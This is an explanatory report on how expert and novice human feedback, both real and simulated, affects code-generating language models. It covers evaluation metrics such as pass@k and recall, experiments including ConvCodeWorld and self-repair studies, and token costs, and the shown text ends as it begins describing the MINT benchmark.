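# Expert and novice human feedback for code-generating language models, and what it costs in tokens and human time

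## Background: how people give feedback to code models

A code model is a language model that people use to write or change computer programs. Someone describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and the model writes it. The program may be wrong or work in a way the person didn't want, so they comment on it. They might point to a wrong total, state a rule the program breaks, or ask for a simpler design. Developers of code models also collect human judgements of code and train new models on them.

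A professional programmer, an accountant and a first-year student will point out different faults in the same program, and an hour of their time costs different amounts. Whether the more expensive feedback is better value depends on how much more often it leads to correct code, and on how much it costs to have the model revise the code again.

### Code models, coding agents and tokens

A code model writes a program one token at a time. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and each is roughly three quarters of an English word. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early code model that OpenAI trained on public Python files. The paper found that tokens designed for English represented code inefficiently, mainly because programs contain so many spaces. Adding tokens that stand for runs of spaces reduced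 the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

Before each new output, the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it: the request, the earlier messages, the code so far and any error messages. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, call the first prompt p₁ and the program the model writes in reply c₁. The model produces its third program, c₃, from all the earlier prompts and programs (p₁, c₁, p₂ and c₂) and the new prompt, p₃.

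Providers charge for text read as well as text written because every token in the context takes computation, including tokens typed an hour ago. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for that model, the company's most capable one on general sale in late 2026. Text that the provider has already processed and kept in a cache costs $0.20 per million tokens. A forty-word comment is about 53 tokens and costs a small fraction of a cent. If the model also reads 50,000 tokens of code and earlier messages, those cost 40 cents at the full price, or one cent from the cache. When a model uses tools, Anthropic also bills for the tool descriptions, because the model reads them too.

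A turn is one message together with the model's work in reply. The message can come from a person or from a simulated user, a language model that researchers prompt to write the comments a person might write. A plain code model usually writes one program per turn. A coding agent does much more, because it is a code model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands between human messages. The output of each command joins the context for the next step. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold, the software that provides the tools and runs the loop. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each human prompt led to around ten actions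 on average.

Coding agents in late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that update that recent models can complete tasks of about one working week. Most of METR's tasks have been self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and ordinary work is messier. According to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from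 13%. So people still step in often, and one comment can now redirect hours of work, whereas in most of the older experiments it concerned a single function.

### How researchers decide whether code is correct

Very different programs can do the same job, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution, a known correct program for the same problem, is a poor way to judge it. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did, on a standard measure of text similarity. They used unit tests instead. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct answer. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem.

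Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small problems for this purpose and named the set HumanEval. Three of them show how the scoring works. A single program from Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9 when the problem asked for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The probability was 0.17 for a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions, counting the first position as zero, and 0.005 for one that decodes text whose letters were rotated in groups of three.

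The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems for which a single program from the model passes all the tests. If Codex writes one program for each of the three problems and only the adding function passes, pass@1 is 33%. Another set of three programs might score higher or lower, and the average over many sets is (0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005) / 3, or about 36%. Codex scored 28.8% over all 164 problems, and today's models score far higher.

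A related score, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Researchers generate n programs for a problem, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If 34 of 200 programs for the odd-number problem are correct, pass@1 is 17%, but pass@10 is about 85%. A model that gets ten tries will therefore solve more problems even without feedback, as long as there is some way to pick out the program that works. A fair experiment on feedback has to compare retries after feedback with the same number of fresh attempts. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison with 2024 models, using automatic test results as feedback. Retries after feedback, on their own, brought only modest gains over fresh attempts and sometimes did worse.

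Studies with several rounds of feedback often also report recall, which is the share of problems solved within a fixed number of turns, usually ten. For example, if the adding function passes on the first try, the odd-number function passes after three comments, and the decoding function never passes, then pass@1 for the first programs is 33% and recall is 67%.

All these scores depend on the quality of the tests. Suppose a program for the odd-number problem adds up every number in an even position without checking whether it is odd. It correctly returns 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and 9 for a list of five threes. It fails only on lists like 30, 13, 24, 321, where it returns 54 instead of 0. If the tests included only the first two lists, the program would count as a success. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that HumanEval+, an extended version of the problem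 set, adds about 764 tests per problem to reduce such scoring errors.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that correctness scores leave out security, readability and ease of maintenance, so adding more correctness tests would not fully measure code quality. An experienced programmer may well spend most of a comment on those matters, and pass@1 would not measure the resulting improvements.

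### Compiler messages, execution feedback and verbal feedback

The faulty odd-number program also helps compare the kinds of feedback a model can receive. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) distinguish fault localisation, which means identifying where in the code the error lies and when it appears, from repair guidance, which means explaining how to correct it.

A compiler checks a program's form before the program runs. Its messages can locate errors such as a missing bracket, or text where a number belongs. In the faulty program only the logic is wrong, so the compiler reports nothing.

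Execution feedback consists of the error messages and test results from running the code. Here it would show that the list 30, 13, 24, 321 should give 0 but gave 54. This helps locate the fault, but it requires someone to have written that test, and it doesn't explain how to fix the code. The amount of detail also varies, and Zheng and colleagues tried versions ranging from a bare pass or fail to a debugger's record of intermediate values. They showed the model results only from public tests and used private tests for the final verdict, which guards against programs that fit only the public tests.

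Verbal feedback is a comment on the code in ordinary language. It may only restate the test result, as in "The last list gives the wrong answer", or it may locate the bug and give a fix, as in "You are adding every number in an even position; check first that it is odd". A comment can also mislead the model. For example, someone who misreads the problem might tell the model to count positions from one, and following this advice would break the two cases that had worked.

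In practice, models receive these kinds of feedback together. Han and colleagues always include compiler messages, because they take almost no resources to obtain, and combine them with three levels of execution feedback (none, some tests, all tests) and three levels of verbal feedback (none, novice, expert), giving nine settings. A coding agent can run commands to get compiler messages and test results itself, so a human comment that only repeats an error message probably helps an agent less than it helped older models, which needed someone else to run the code.

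### Feedback during a task and feedback in training

When a person comments during a task, the comment is added to the model's context but doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what it writes. Suppose an accountant tells the agent on Monday that refunds belong in the month of the original sale. The agent can apply that rule for the rest of the session, but a new session on Tuesday starts without it unless somebody has saved it in a file that the agent loads at the start.

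In training, developers assemble many examples, such as faulty programs with comments and corrected versions, and adjust the model's parameters until it is more likely to produce the corrected versions. This affects every later user, including those whose problems nobody commented on. Zheng and colleagues give a simple example that uses test results instead of human comments. They had Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, attempt programming-contest problems up to three times each. They discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong program and trained the model on the rest. On a separate set of problems, with up to three tries and one final submission, the model's success rate rose from 24.1% to 29.7%.

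The content of a model's training examples can also affect which comments it later uses well. Han and colleagues compared DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open model, with ReflectionCoder, a version that its developers had trained further to repair code from full test results and novice-style comments. When simulated users gave those same kinds of feedback, ReflectionCoder solved 50.4% of problems within ten turns and the original model solved 48.2%. When they gave expert-style comments and no test results, ReflectionCoder solved 79.1% and the original model solved 82.8%. The differences are small and both models are long outdated, so this is better evidence that training on one kind of feedback can make a model worse at using another than of how large the effect is today.

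### Four meanings of "expertise"

Researchers who compare expert with novice feedback do not all mean the same thing by "expert". At least four meanings are in use.

One kind of expertise is programming skill. A software engineer with ten years of practice may see at once that a loop runs one step too far, even in a payroll program whose tax rules she has never read. Studies usually establish this skill from a person's background. METR, for example, times professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. But the skill is narrower than a job title suggests. Anthropic mentions a senior engineer who is a beginner when asking a first question about the programming language Rust.

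Domain expertise is knowledge of the problem a program must solve. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who notices the case it mishandles at the end of the month. This person might be unable to read the script.

In some controlled experiments, the "expert" is a commenter with access to a reference solution. Such a commenter can point out an error without being able to solve the problem, like a teaching assistant marking homework from an answer key. Han and colleagues simulated an expert this way by showing GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the faulty program next to the correct one. Their simulated novice mostly put compiler and test output into words. Working programmers seldom have a reference solution, since anyone who already had the correct program would have little reason to ask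 a model for it.

Records of real sessions usually don't include the user's qualifications or a correct answer to check against, so researchers may rate expert-like behaviour from the transcript. Anthropic had a model place each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depends on how precisely the person gives directions, what they ask the agent to verify, and whether they correct the agent more often than it corrects them. Someone who writes "copy the table first, then check that the row counts match" would probably rate highly whatever their profession, while a skilled engineer who types only "fix it" would probably rate low. A model also judged from the same transcripts whether each session succeeded, so a session that happens to go smoothly could raise both the expertise rating and the success rating.

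Results under one of these meanings need not hold under another. If comments written with a reference solution lead to many more correct programs, then accurate, specific comments help, but a senior engineer who has to find the fault before describing it might not write comments as good. If highly rated users succeed more often, a company cannot infer that it should hire people with longer programming careers, because the rating may mostly reflect how well those users knew their own business.

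## What an expert's comment contains that a novice's does not

For *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues hired people to comment on programs written by a small code model that is now long outdated. One program was supposed to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list. It sorts the list and adds the first three numbers. For the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, it correctly returns 37. For the list 5, −2, 8, 0, 1, it adds −2, 0 and 1 and returns −1 instead of 14 (1 + 5 + 8).

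### The parts of a comment

Someone who runs the function might comment, "The answer is wrong." The comment doesn't include which lists trigger the fault, which line causes it or what to change, so the model has to infer all three.

The comment "It fails on a list with negatives" localises the fault, but the model still has to choose a repair, and several wrong ones fit the comment. The model could drop the negative numbers and keep zero, which gives 6 for the second list, or ignore the minus signs, which gives 3.

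"Drop zero and negatives before sorting" is repair guidance. It specifies what to do with zero and where in the program to do it, so the model only has to write one line. The position matters because a program that picked the first three numbers before dropping zero and negatives would return 1.

The person who commented on this program for Chen, Scheurer and colleagues pointed out that the code finds the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive ones, and said it should disregard negatives and zero. The researchers had asked commenters to give both the error and the fix, and listed a comment with only the fix as an example of bad feedback. They also asked commenters not to write out whole lines of code.

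A comment can be specific and still be wrong. Someone who tries only the second list might advise sorting from largest to smallest, which happens to give 14 for that list but gives 150 for the first. A detailed mistake may do more harm than a vague remark, since the model may follow it exactly.

Comments also differ in the size of the change they propose. Dropping the unwanted numbers is a small change. A larger one would replace the sorting with a single pass through the list that keeps the three smallest positive numbers found so far. That would also work, but the model would have to write more new code and could make more mistakes. Large changes are worth proposing when the program's method is so unsuitable that no small edit can fix it.

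Finally, the commenter may express uncertainty. The task doesn't specify what the function should return when a list has only two positive numbers. Someone who writes "I'm not sure whether this should be an error" shows the model which point to check, whereas a confident guess would look like a requirement.

### Programmers' comments compared with GPT-4's own

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tests whether better comments lead to more correct repairs. Most of the paper is about models that repair their own code, which often brought little gain over fresh attempts. In the last experiment, people wrote the comments instead of the model. The model was an early 2023 version of GPT-4, which today's models far surpass, so the pass rates are outdated, but the analysis of the comments is still useful.

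The researchers chose 20 problems from APPS, a collection of Python programming challenges. Fourteen were introductory, three were at the level of a job interview and three came from programming competitions. For each problem they took two GPT-4 programs that had failed the tests, 40 in all. Sixteen participants each explained in their own words what was wrong with five programs, so every program received comments from two people. The participants also saw the error message and two explanations by GPT-4, which they could use or ignore. They could run code and search online.

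GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each human comment. For comparison, it also wrote two comments of its own on each program and 25 repairs for each of those. This gave 2,000 repairs from each set of comments.

| Difficulty | Faulty programs | Repairs that passed, human comments | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 28 | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| Interview | 6 | 45.7% | 19.3% |
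| Competition | 6 | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| All | 40 | 52.6% | 33.3% |

The relative advantage of human comments grew with difficulty, from about one and a half times as many passing repairs on introductory problems to four times as many on competition problems. But the competition figure is weak evidence, because only 44 of the 300 repairs passed, and 35 of those were repairs of a single program.

Olausson and colleagues read all 160 comments and judged 7 of the 80 human comments obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. Only two human comments contained blocks of code or pseudocode, so the model was not simply copying a solution people had written.

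One of GPT-4's inaccurate comments concerned a vote-counting program. The task was to name the candidate with more votes than anyone else, but the program required more than half of all votes. GPT-4 recommended accepting exactly half as well, which would not fix the fault. The inaccurate human comments could be closer to correct. In one problem, two players divide a pile of cards and each must take at least one. A participant correctly located the fault, which was that the program started from a case in which one player takes everything. The participant then recommended starting from negative infinity, but the program was looking for a minimum and needed positive infinity.

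The researchers attribute the gap in pass rates to people's greater accuracy, greater ability to propose large changes, and willingness to express uncertainty. The evidence for accuracy is by far the strongest. Of 80 comments each, 73 from people and 48 from GPT-4 seemed accurate. People proposed large changes in 23 comments and GPT-4 in 18, but among the comments that seemed accurate, the shares were almost equal, at 21 of 73 (29%) for people and 13 of 48 (27%) for GPT-4. GPT-4 never expressed uncertainty, but people did so in only 7 comments, too few to account for much of the gap.

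A rough calculation suggests that accuracy could explain nearly all of the difference in pass rates between human and GPT-4 comments. If no inaccurate comment ever led to a passing repair, then about 58% of the repairs based on accurate human comments passed (52.6% divided by 73/80), and so did about 56% of those based on accurate GPT-4 comments (33.3% divided by 48/80). The assumption is too strong, because models sometimes fix a program despite a bad comment. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues saw this often with InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. Still, the calculation shows that people could have gotten these results mostly by being right more often, without a better style of comment.

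Chen, Scheurer and colleagues also compared the content of 50 human and 50 InstructGPT comments, chosen at random. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and were all relevant. InstructGPT's addressed 1.1 on average, and 8% of them had nothing to do with the program. One program was supposed to attach a count to each group of numbers in a list, but it nested the groups incorrectly. A person explained how to unpack them, while InstructGPT's comment was that the function worked as intended. However, repairs passed less often when a comment addressed many bugs at once, though programs with many bugs are presumably also harder to repair.

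One human comment in the experiment by Olausson and colleagues contains most of the parts. The task was to find the cheapest set of squares on a map for neutral soldiers to guard so that two armies could not reach each other. GPT-4's program looked for the cheapest path between the armies. The participant explained that guarding one path would leave longer paths open, and suggested that the program probably needed a min-cut algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to separate two parts of a network. The participant thus identified the faulty idea and proposed a large change, with some doubt about the details. A beginner could have seen that the program printed the wrong number, but would probably not have known that a standard method for this problem exists.

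### What the experiment leaves open about expertise

The experiment compares programmers with a model, not experts with novices. Olausson and colleagues call the participants experts, but 15 of the 16 were graduate students and one was a professional machine learning engineer. Other researchers might have classed such students as novices. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) describes a study that compared 30 professionals with 21 advanced students and counted the students as novices because they had little experience of the programming style in question.

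The results also varied greatly between participants. For three of the 40 programs, all 25 repairs passed with one person's comment and none passed with the other's. For ten programs, no repair passed with either comment. The researchers didn't report whether the more experienced person usually wrote the better comment. They also matched programs to participants' experience with Python and competitive programming, so stronger participants may have had harder programs.

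The researchers also did not record how long each person took. They asked participants for about an hour in total, or roughly 12 minutes per program, but someone may have spent two minutes on one comment and half an hour on another. Participants could read GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so their comments may be better or worse than what they would have written alone.

### Comments at four stages of the work

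All the comments so far came after the program had failed. An expert can also step in earlier. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELABORATION*, sort human feedback by the stage of work at which it arrives. For the three-smallest-numbers function, the stages might look like this:

- **Understanding the problem:** "Zero doesn't count as positive."
- **Planning a solution:** "Filter the list first, then sort it, then add the first three."
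- **Coding:** "Build a new list that contains only the numbers above zero, and sort that one."
- **Debugging:** "For 5, −2, 8, 0, 1 you return −1, because you are adding numbers that aren't positive."

Yang and colleagues collected 8,320 problems from two programming-contest websites and had simulated users comment at every stage, for up to ten rounds per stage. The "student" relied on the underlying model's existing knowledge, while the "teacher" could also consult notes on the problem and reference solutions. The code models dated from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind today's. On problems published after their training data ended, they solved an average of 23.3% without comments, 26.4% with the student's comments and 32.6% with the teacher's.

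Comments at the coding stage raised the success rate most. Comments on understanding the problem raised it least, because the models already summarized the requirements accurately for 96% of easy problems and 90% of hard ones. Planning left more room for help, since the models chose a suitable algorithm for 72% of easy problems but only 41% of hard ones.

The advantage of coding-stage comments is harder to interpret, because those comments were also the longest. Yang and colleagues print two of them about the eight queens puzzle, in which eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In about 40 words, the student recommends a list to represent the board, some placeholder values and functions to check each placement. The teacher's comment is three times as long and also gives the steps: reject a square if an earlier queen stands in the same column or on either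 diagonal, otherwise record the column, and stop when every row has a queen. These steps describe most of the program, and the teacher could write them easily with the reference solution at hand.

Debugging comments from simulated users helped only slightly, but Yang and colleagues found a large improvement when real people commented at this stage. Five computer science graduate students worked with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, on 300 problems. The model solved 33% of them alone, 38% after compiler messages and comments from a simulated user, and 62% after the students also commented. On hard problems, the students' comments raised the share solved from 8% to 29%.

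Accuracy again seems to be the main reason. Of the errors the students reported, 81% were real, compared with 23% for the simulated user. The students also found 71% of the real errors, while the simulated user found 40%. When a comment correctly identified a bug, the model fixed it 87% of the time for students' comments and 75% for the simulated user's, a much smaller difference than in finding the bugs. The students mattered most for faults of logic, like the one in the three-smallest-numbers function. The simulated user's comments reduced simple errors of form from 33 to 10, but faults of logic only from 350 to 239. With the students' comments, 123 faults of logic remained.

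The students could use any resources, including the reference solutions, so these results probably overstate how well they would have done unaided. How much students can add also depends on the help the model has already received. In a smaller test at the coding stage, GPT-4 Turbo solved 20 of 60 problems alone, 25 with comments from the simulated teacher, and 29 when students added their own. The teacher had already drawn on the correct program, so the students had less to add.

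### Comments by real novices and real experts

Yang and colleagues left novices out of their experiments because they assumed novices have little useful feedback to give. That may be true, but they didn't test it. There seems to be no published experiment in which real novices and experts comment on the same faulty programs and a code model then attempts repairs from each comment.

Even studies that only collect comments from both groups on the same code are rare. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* reports one, but its participants were documenting a program, not correcting it. Experts and novices wrote a similar number of comments. In the files containing the working code, the experts mostly described whole functions, while the novices mostly described individual lines. If people look for faults the same way they document code, a novice might question the line that adds the first three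 numbers, and an expert might notice that nothing in the function deals with the word "positive".

Code review, in which programmers comment on a colleague's changes before they are added to a project, provides more evidence. In *Explaining Explanations*, Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 793 review comments from five public Google projects. In 42% of the comments, the reviewer proposed a change without giving a reason. When novices gave a reason, they mostly stated the cause of the problem, while experienced reviewers gave a wider range of reasons and more often mentioned future consequences. For instance, an experienced reviewer might warn that the faulty function rearranges the original list by sorting it with Python's `list.sort()`, which could disrupt another part of the program that relies on the old order. A test that checks only the returned sum would not reveal this.

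Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, summarise earlier studies that found a similar pattern. Inexperienced reviewers often comment on appearance or express confusion, while experienced ones more often find faults in what the code does. In their examples, a reviewer heavily involved in one part of a project noticed that a missing value would crash the program. Two reviewers with almost no history in the code wrote that a full stop would look better than a semicolon, and that two names were confusing. Lin and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show how common it is.

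The code review studies have two weaknesses as evidence about novices. The reviewers commented on different code, and projects may well give harder changes to experienced people, who then have more serious faults to find. The "novices" were also not beginners. Widyasari and colleagues ranked reviewers by how many changes they had reviewed, counted the top 27% as experienced and called the other 185 novices. Some of these may have been skilled programmers who had recently joined a project.

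Knowing the particular code may matter as much as general skill. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) finds that reviewers who know the code better are more likely to give useful feedback. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) links useful comments to earlier work on the same file, although usefulness doesn't rise steadily with experience. A senior engineer who is new to a project may therefore write less useful comments than a junior colleague who has maintained it for a year. When a coding agent has just written a whole new program, neither has that advantage, and both have to read the code before they can say where it goes wrong.

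## Experiments with simulated novices and experts

Researchers have compared novice and expert comments on the same faulty program by having language models play both people. Simulated users can comment on thousands of programs at little cost. But the researchers choose what each simulated person can see, and that choice can largely determine the result.

### How ConvCodeWorld works

Han and colleagues built *ConvCodeWorld* from 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of practical tasks such as plotting data or sending an email. Each problem has 5.6 tests on average. An experiment runs like this:

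1. The code model writes a program from the problem description.
2. If the program fails, the model receives compiler messages. Depending on the setting, it also receives results from the first three tests or from all of them, and a comment from a simulated novice or expert.
3. The model reads the problem, its latest program and the feedback, and writes a new program.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a program passes every test or the model has had ten rounds of feedback.

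GPT-4o writes the comments for both the simulated novice and the simulated expert, with worked examples to imitate. In one example, a function sorts a list from largest to smallest when it should do the opposite. The novice pastes in the error message, says the order is wrong and suspects that Python has a simpler way to sort. The expert identifies the comparison to reverse, recommends Python's built-in sorting function and explains that the current method is slow on long lists. For the expert's comments, GPT-4o is instructed to compare the faulty program with the reference solution and suggest corrections without revealing the solution or writing the corrected code.

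Han and colleagues report recall within the ten rounds and mean reciprocal rank, which also rewards speed. A problem scores 1 if the first program passes, 1/2 if the second does, 1/3 if the third does, and so on, or 0 if none passes. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all problems. Suppose a model is given three problems and solves the first with its first program, solves the second with its fourth program, after three comments, and never solves the third. Its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3, or about 42%. If the second problem had taken only one comment, the mean reciprocal rank would be 50%, while recall would be 67% in both cases.

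### Results for a stronger and a weaker model

The table shows recall for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Today's models far surpass both, so the differences between rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

| Feedback in each round | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Novice comments, no tests | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Some tests | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Some tests and novice comments | 60.8% | 43.3% |
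| All tests | 67.6% | 37.5% |
| All tests and novice comments | 69.6% | 48.2% |
| Expert comments, no tests | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| Expert comments and some tests | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| Expert comments and all tests | 86.2% | 83.1% |

With expert comments and no tests, GPT-4o solved more problems than with novice comments and all the tests, by 12.7 percentage points, and DeepSeek-Coder did so by 34.6 points. The two models then had the same recall, but DeepSeek-Coder, the weaker model, needed more comments to reach it (its mean reciprocal rank was 53.3%, against 63.3% for GPT-4o). With expert comments and all the tests, GPT-4o was slightly quicker than the older GPT-4, with a mean reciprocal rank of 65.3% against 64.8%, but GPT-4 solved more problems in the end (92.5% against 86.2%).

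The rise from 50.8% overstates what feedback adds, because a model with feedback can write up to eleven programs, and Han and colleagues did not compare this with eleven independent attempts without feedback. In the rows with all tests, the model also receives results from the same tests used to score it. Comparing novice with expert comments is fairer, because the model gets the same number of rounds with either.

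### Why novice comments helped weaker models more

When all tests were available, novice comments raised GPT-4o's recall by 2.0 points and DeepSeek-Coder's by 10.7. With only some of the tests, they raised GPT-4o's recall by 0.3 points, or about three problems out of 1,140. Without novice comments, the additional tests did not improve DeepSeek-Coder's recall, which was 37.7% with some tests and 37.5% with all of them. The additional tests did help DeepSeek-Coder when a novice described the results in words.

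Han and colleagues conclude that strong models can work out a repair from raw test results, while weaker ones need someone to explain the results first. A raw result may show only that a function returned one list when the test expected another. With an explanation such as "the list is in descending order instead of ascending", the model doesn't have to work out how the two lists differ.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the comments, so DeepSeek-Coder received a stronger model's interpretation of the test results, whereas GPT-4o received its own. The results for Llama 3.1 70B fit this explanation better. With all tests and no comments, it scored 64.8%, nearly as high as GPT-4o, yet it gained 6.0 points from the novice feedback, three times as much as GPT-4o did. If this explanation is right, part of the measured benefit of "novice" feedback comes from adding a second, stronger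 model. A real beginner who could not interpret the test results would not provide that part.

### When extra feedback or training made things worse

Some models did worse when they received test results along with expert comments. Recall for Qwen1.5 32B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, fell from 75.9% with expert comments alone to 61.8% with some tests added and 57.1% with all of them. Han and colleagues suggest that receiving several kinds of feedback at once distracts smaller models. The 72B version improved from 84.4% to 87.2% with all the tests. But size cannot be the only cause, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also improved, from 80.9% to 83.7%. The researchers think training data may explain this exception, but they did not test the idea.

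Training on one mix of feedback didn't reliably help with others, for either the smaller or the 33B version of ReflectionCoder. The 33B version was trained on full test results with novice comments. It solved 57.2% of problems with that mix, barely more than the 56.6% solved by DeepSeek-Coder, the model it was based on. With expert comments alone, it solved 81.4%, fewer than the original model's 85.4%. One plausible reason is that the training examples gave practice in finding a cause from symptoms, whereas an expert comment already contains the cause, so the model mainly has to follow instructions.

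Training for longer reasoning had a similar effect on one model. With full test results and no comments, Llama 3.3 70B solved 67.7% of problems, and a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.7%. With expert comments alone, the original solved 84.6% and the reasoning-trained version solved 82.0%. A Qwen model with similar training solved more problems in most settings, so reasoning training does not always make a model worse at using advice. These early 2025 models are the newest that Han and colleagues tested.

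### A static version with stored conversations

Simulated comments cost about 1.5% of what Han and colleagues estimate human ones would, but the expense still adds up when every model needs a new set. So they also made ConvCodeBench, a static version that replays stored conversations in which GPT-4o commented on programs by CodeLlama 7B, a weak model. A new model receives each stored program with its feedback and tries to repair it. The next round uses another stored CodeLlama program, regardless of the new model's repair.

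The static version ranked models in nearly the same order as the live one, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Using a weak model to write the stored programs was important. When GPT-4 wrote them instead, and the feedback was expert comments without tests, GPT-4o and CodeLlama 7B both reached 91.9% recall, compared with 82.3% and 61.7% respectively in live conversations. GPT-4's programs were presumably so close to correct that even a weak model could finish them.

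A high rank correlation means that the static version is a good substitute for the live one, but it doesn't show that either resembles work with real people. CodeLlama's mistakes are also poorly suited to testing current models, which probably make different mistakes.

### What the simulated novice could not say

Without test results, the novice's comments had essentially no effect on any model. For the 17 models in the main comparison, recall never differed by more than 0.1 points from recall with compiler messages alone. The simulation left the novice with almost nothing to say, so these results don't show that beginners' feedback is worthless. The novice could draw only on compiler messages, and the programs rarely contained errors that a compiler would catch. Even CodeLlama 7B, the weakest model in the comparison, produced no compiler errors in its first programs.

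Real beginners can also get information by running the program and looking at what happens. Someone who asked for a chart can see that the axes are swapped, and an accountant can see that refunds are missing from a total, even if neither can read the code. Beginners also know what they wanted, which the problem description may not fully state.

In one conversation that Han and colleagues print, GPT-4 had written a program to receive a message and forward it by email, and two tests failed. The simulated novice copied out both error messages and guessed that the network connection was at fault. GPT-4 returned the program unchanged. Both messages ended in a function that reads a line of typed input, so the more likely cause is that the program stops to ask for the sender's address, and nobody is there to type it during an automatic test. A real beginner who ran the program would have seen it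 ask for an email address, and could have mentioned that without understanding the error messages.

### How much the expert gained from seeing the answer

The simulated expert had the opposite advantage, because it saw the reference solution, which contains decisions that no one, however skilled, could infer from the problem. In one comment that Han and colleagues print, the simulated expert recommends renaming a part of the program from `EmailHandler` to `EmailRequestHandler` to match the reference solution, and deleting some error handling that the reference solution lacks. A senior engineer who saw only the problem and the faulty program might well have kept the original name and the error handling.

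The researchers present that comment as an example of leakage, but a comment can also reveal such decisions less obviously. Another program, meant to plot random points, generated them as coordinate pairs. GPT-4o called the program functional but recommended generating the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately. The two methods produce different points even when Python's random generator starts from the same number. If a test checks for exact points, only one method will pass, and a programmer without the reference solution would have no reason to prefer it.

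These hidden requirements may be common in BigCodeBench. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) used the same benchmark to test a method for helping people check generated code, and many of the remaining failures came from operations that the problem descriptions don't mention. The simulated expert in *ConvCodeWorld* may therefore have helped partly by supplying missing requirements, which a real expert could do only by knowing what the user wanted.

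Han and colleagues address the worry about leakage with two measurements. They searched the comments for mentions of the "ground truth code", their prompt's name for the reference solution. GPT-4 mentioned it in 51.1% of its comments, GPT-4 Turbo in 31.4% and GPT-4o in 2.5%. This is one reason they chose GPT-4o as the commenter. They also found that only 0.1% of GPT-4o's comments included corrected code.

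The researchers also gave the models the reference solution in place of a comment. After one round, GPT-4's success rate rose from 46.0% to 70.0% with an expert comment and to 97.9% with the solution. GPT-4o's rose from 50.8% to 68.5% with a comment and to 79.7% with the solution. Another table in the paper gives lower results for expert comments, 67.1% for GPT-4 and 64.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers argue that if the comments had simply contained the solution, they should have worked as well as the solution did.

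This is good evidence that GPT-4o rarely copied out the answer, but it doesn't show that someone without the answer could have written the same comments. The phrase search would miss a comment that advised renaming `EmailHandler` without mentioning the reference solution. A comment can also contain one decisive detail from the solution and still help less than the whole program would.

The expert's access to the answer seems to have mattered more than its ability. Han and colleagues had four models play the expert for GPT-4o and gave each the reference solution. After one comment, GPT-4o solved 62.5% of problems with GPT-4 Turbo as the expert, 63.4% with GPT-4, 64.2% with GPT-4o itself and 65.8% with Llama 3.1 70B. These scores differ by about 3 points, but all are at least 11.7 points higher than GPT-4o's score without a comment.

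### Comments with and without the answer in MINT

*ConvCodeWorld* has no setting in which a skilled commenter works without the reference solution. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this, but with models that are now long outdated. Its 586 tasks cover reasoning, household decisions and programming, with 136 in programming. A model can run Python code and has up to five turns. It learns at most that its answer is wrong, unless comments are turned on, in which case GPT-4 also gives it advice at each turn.

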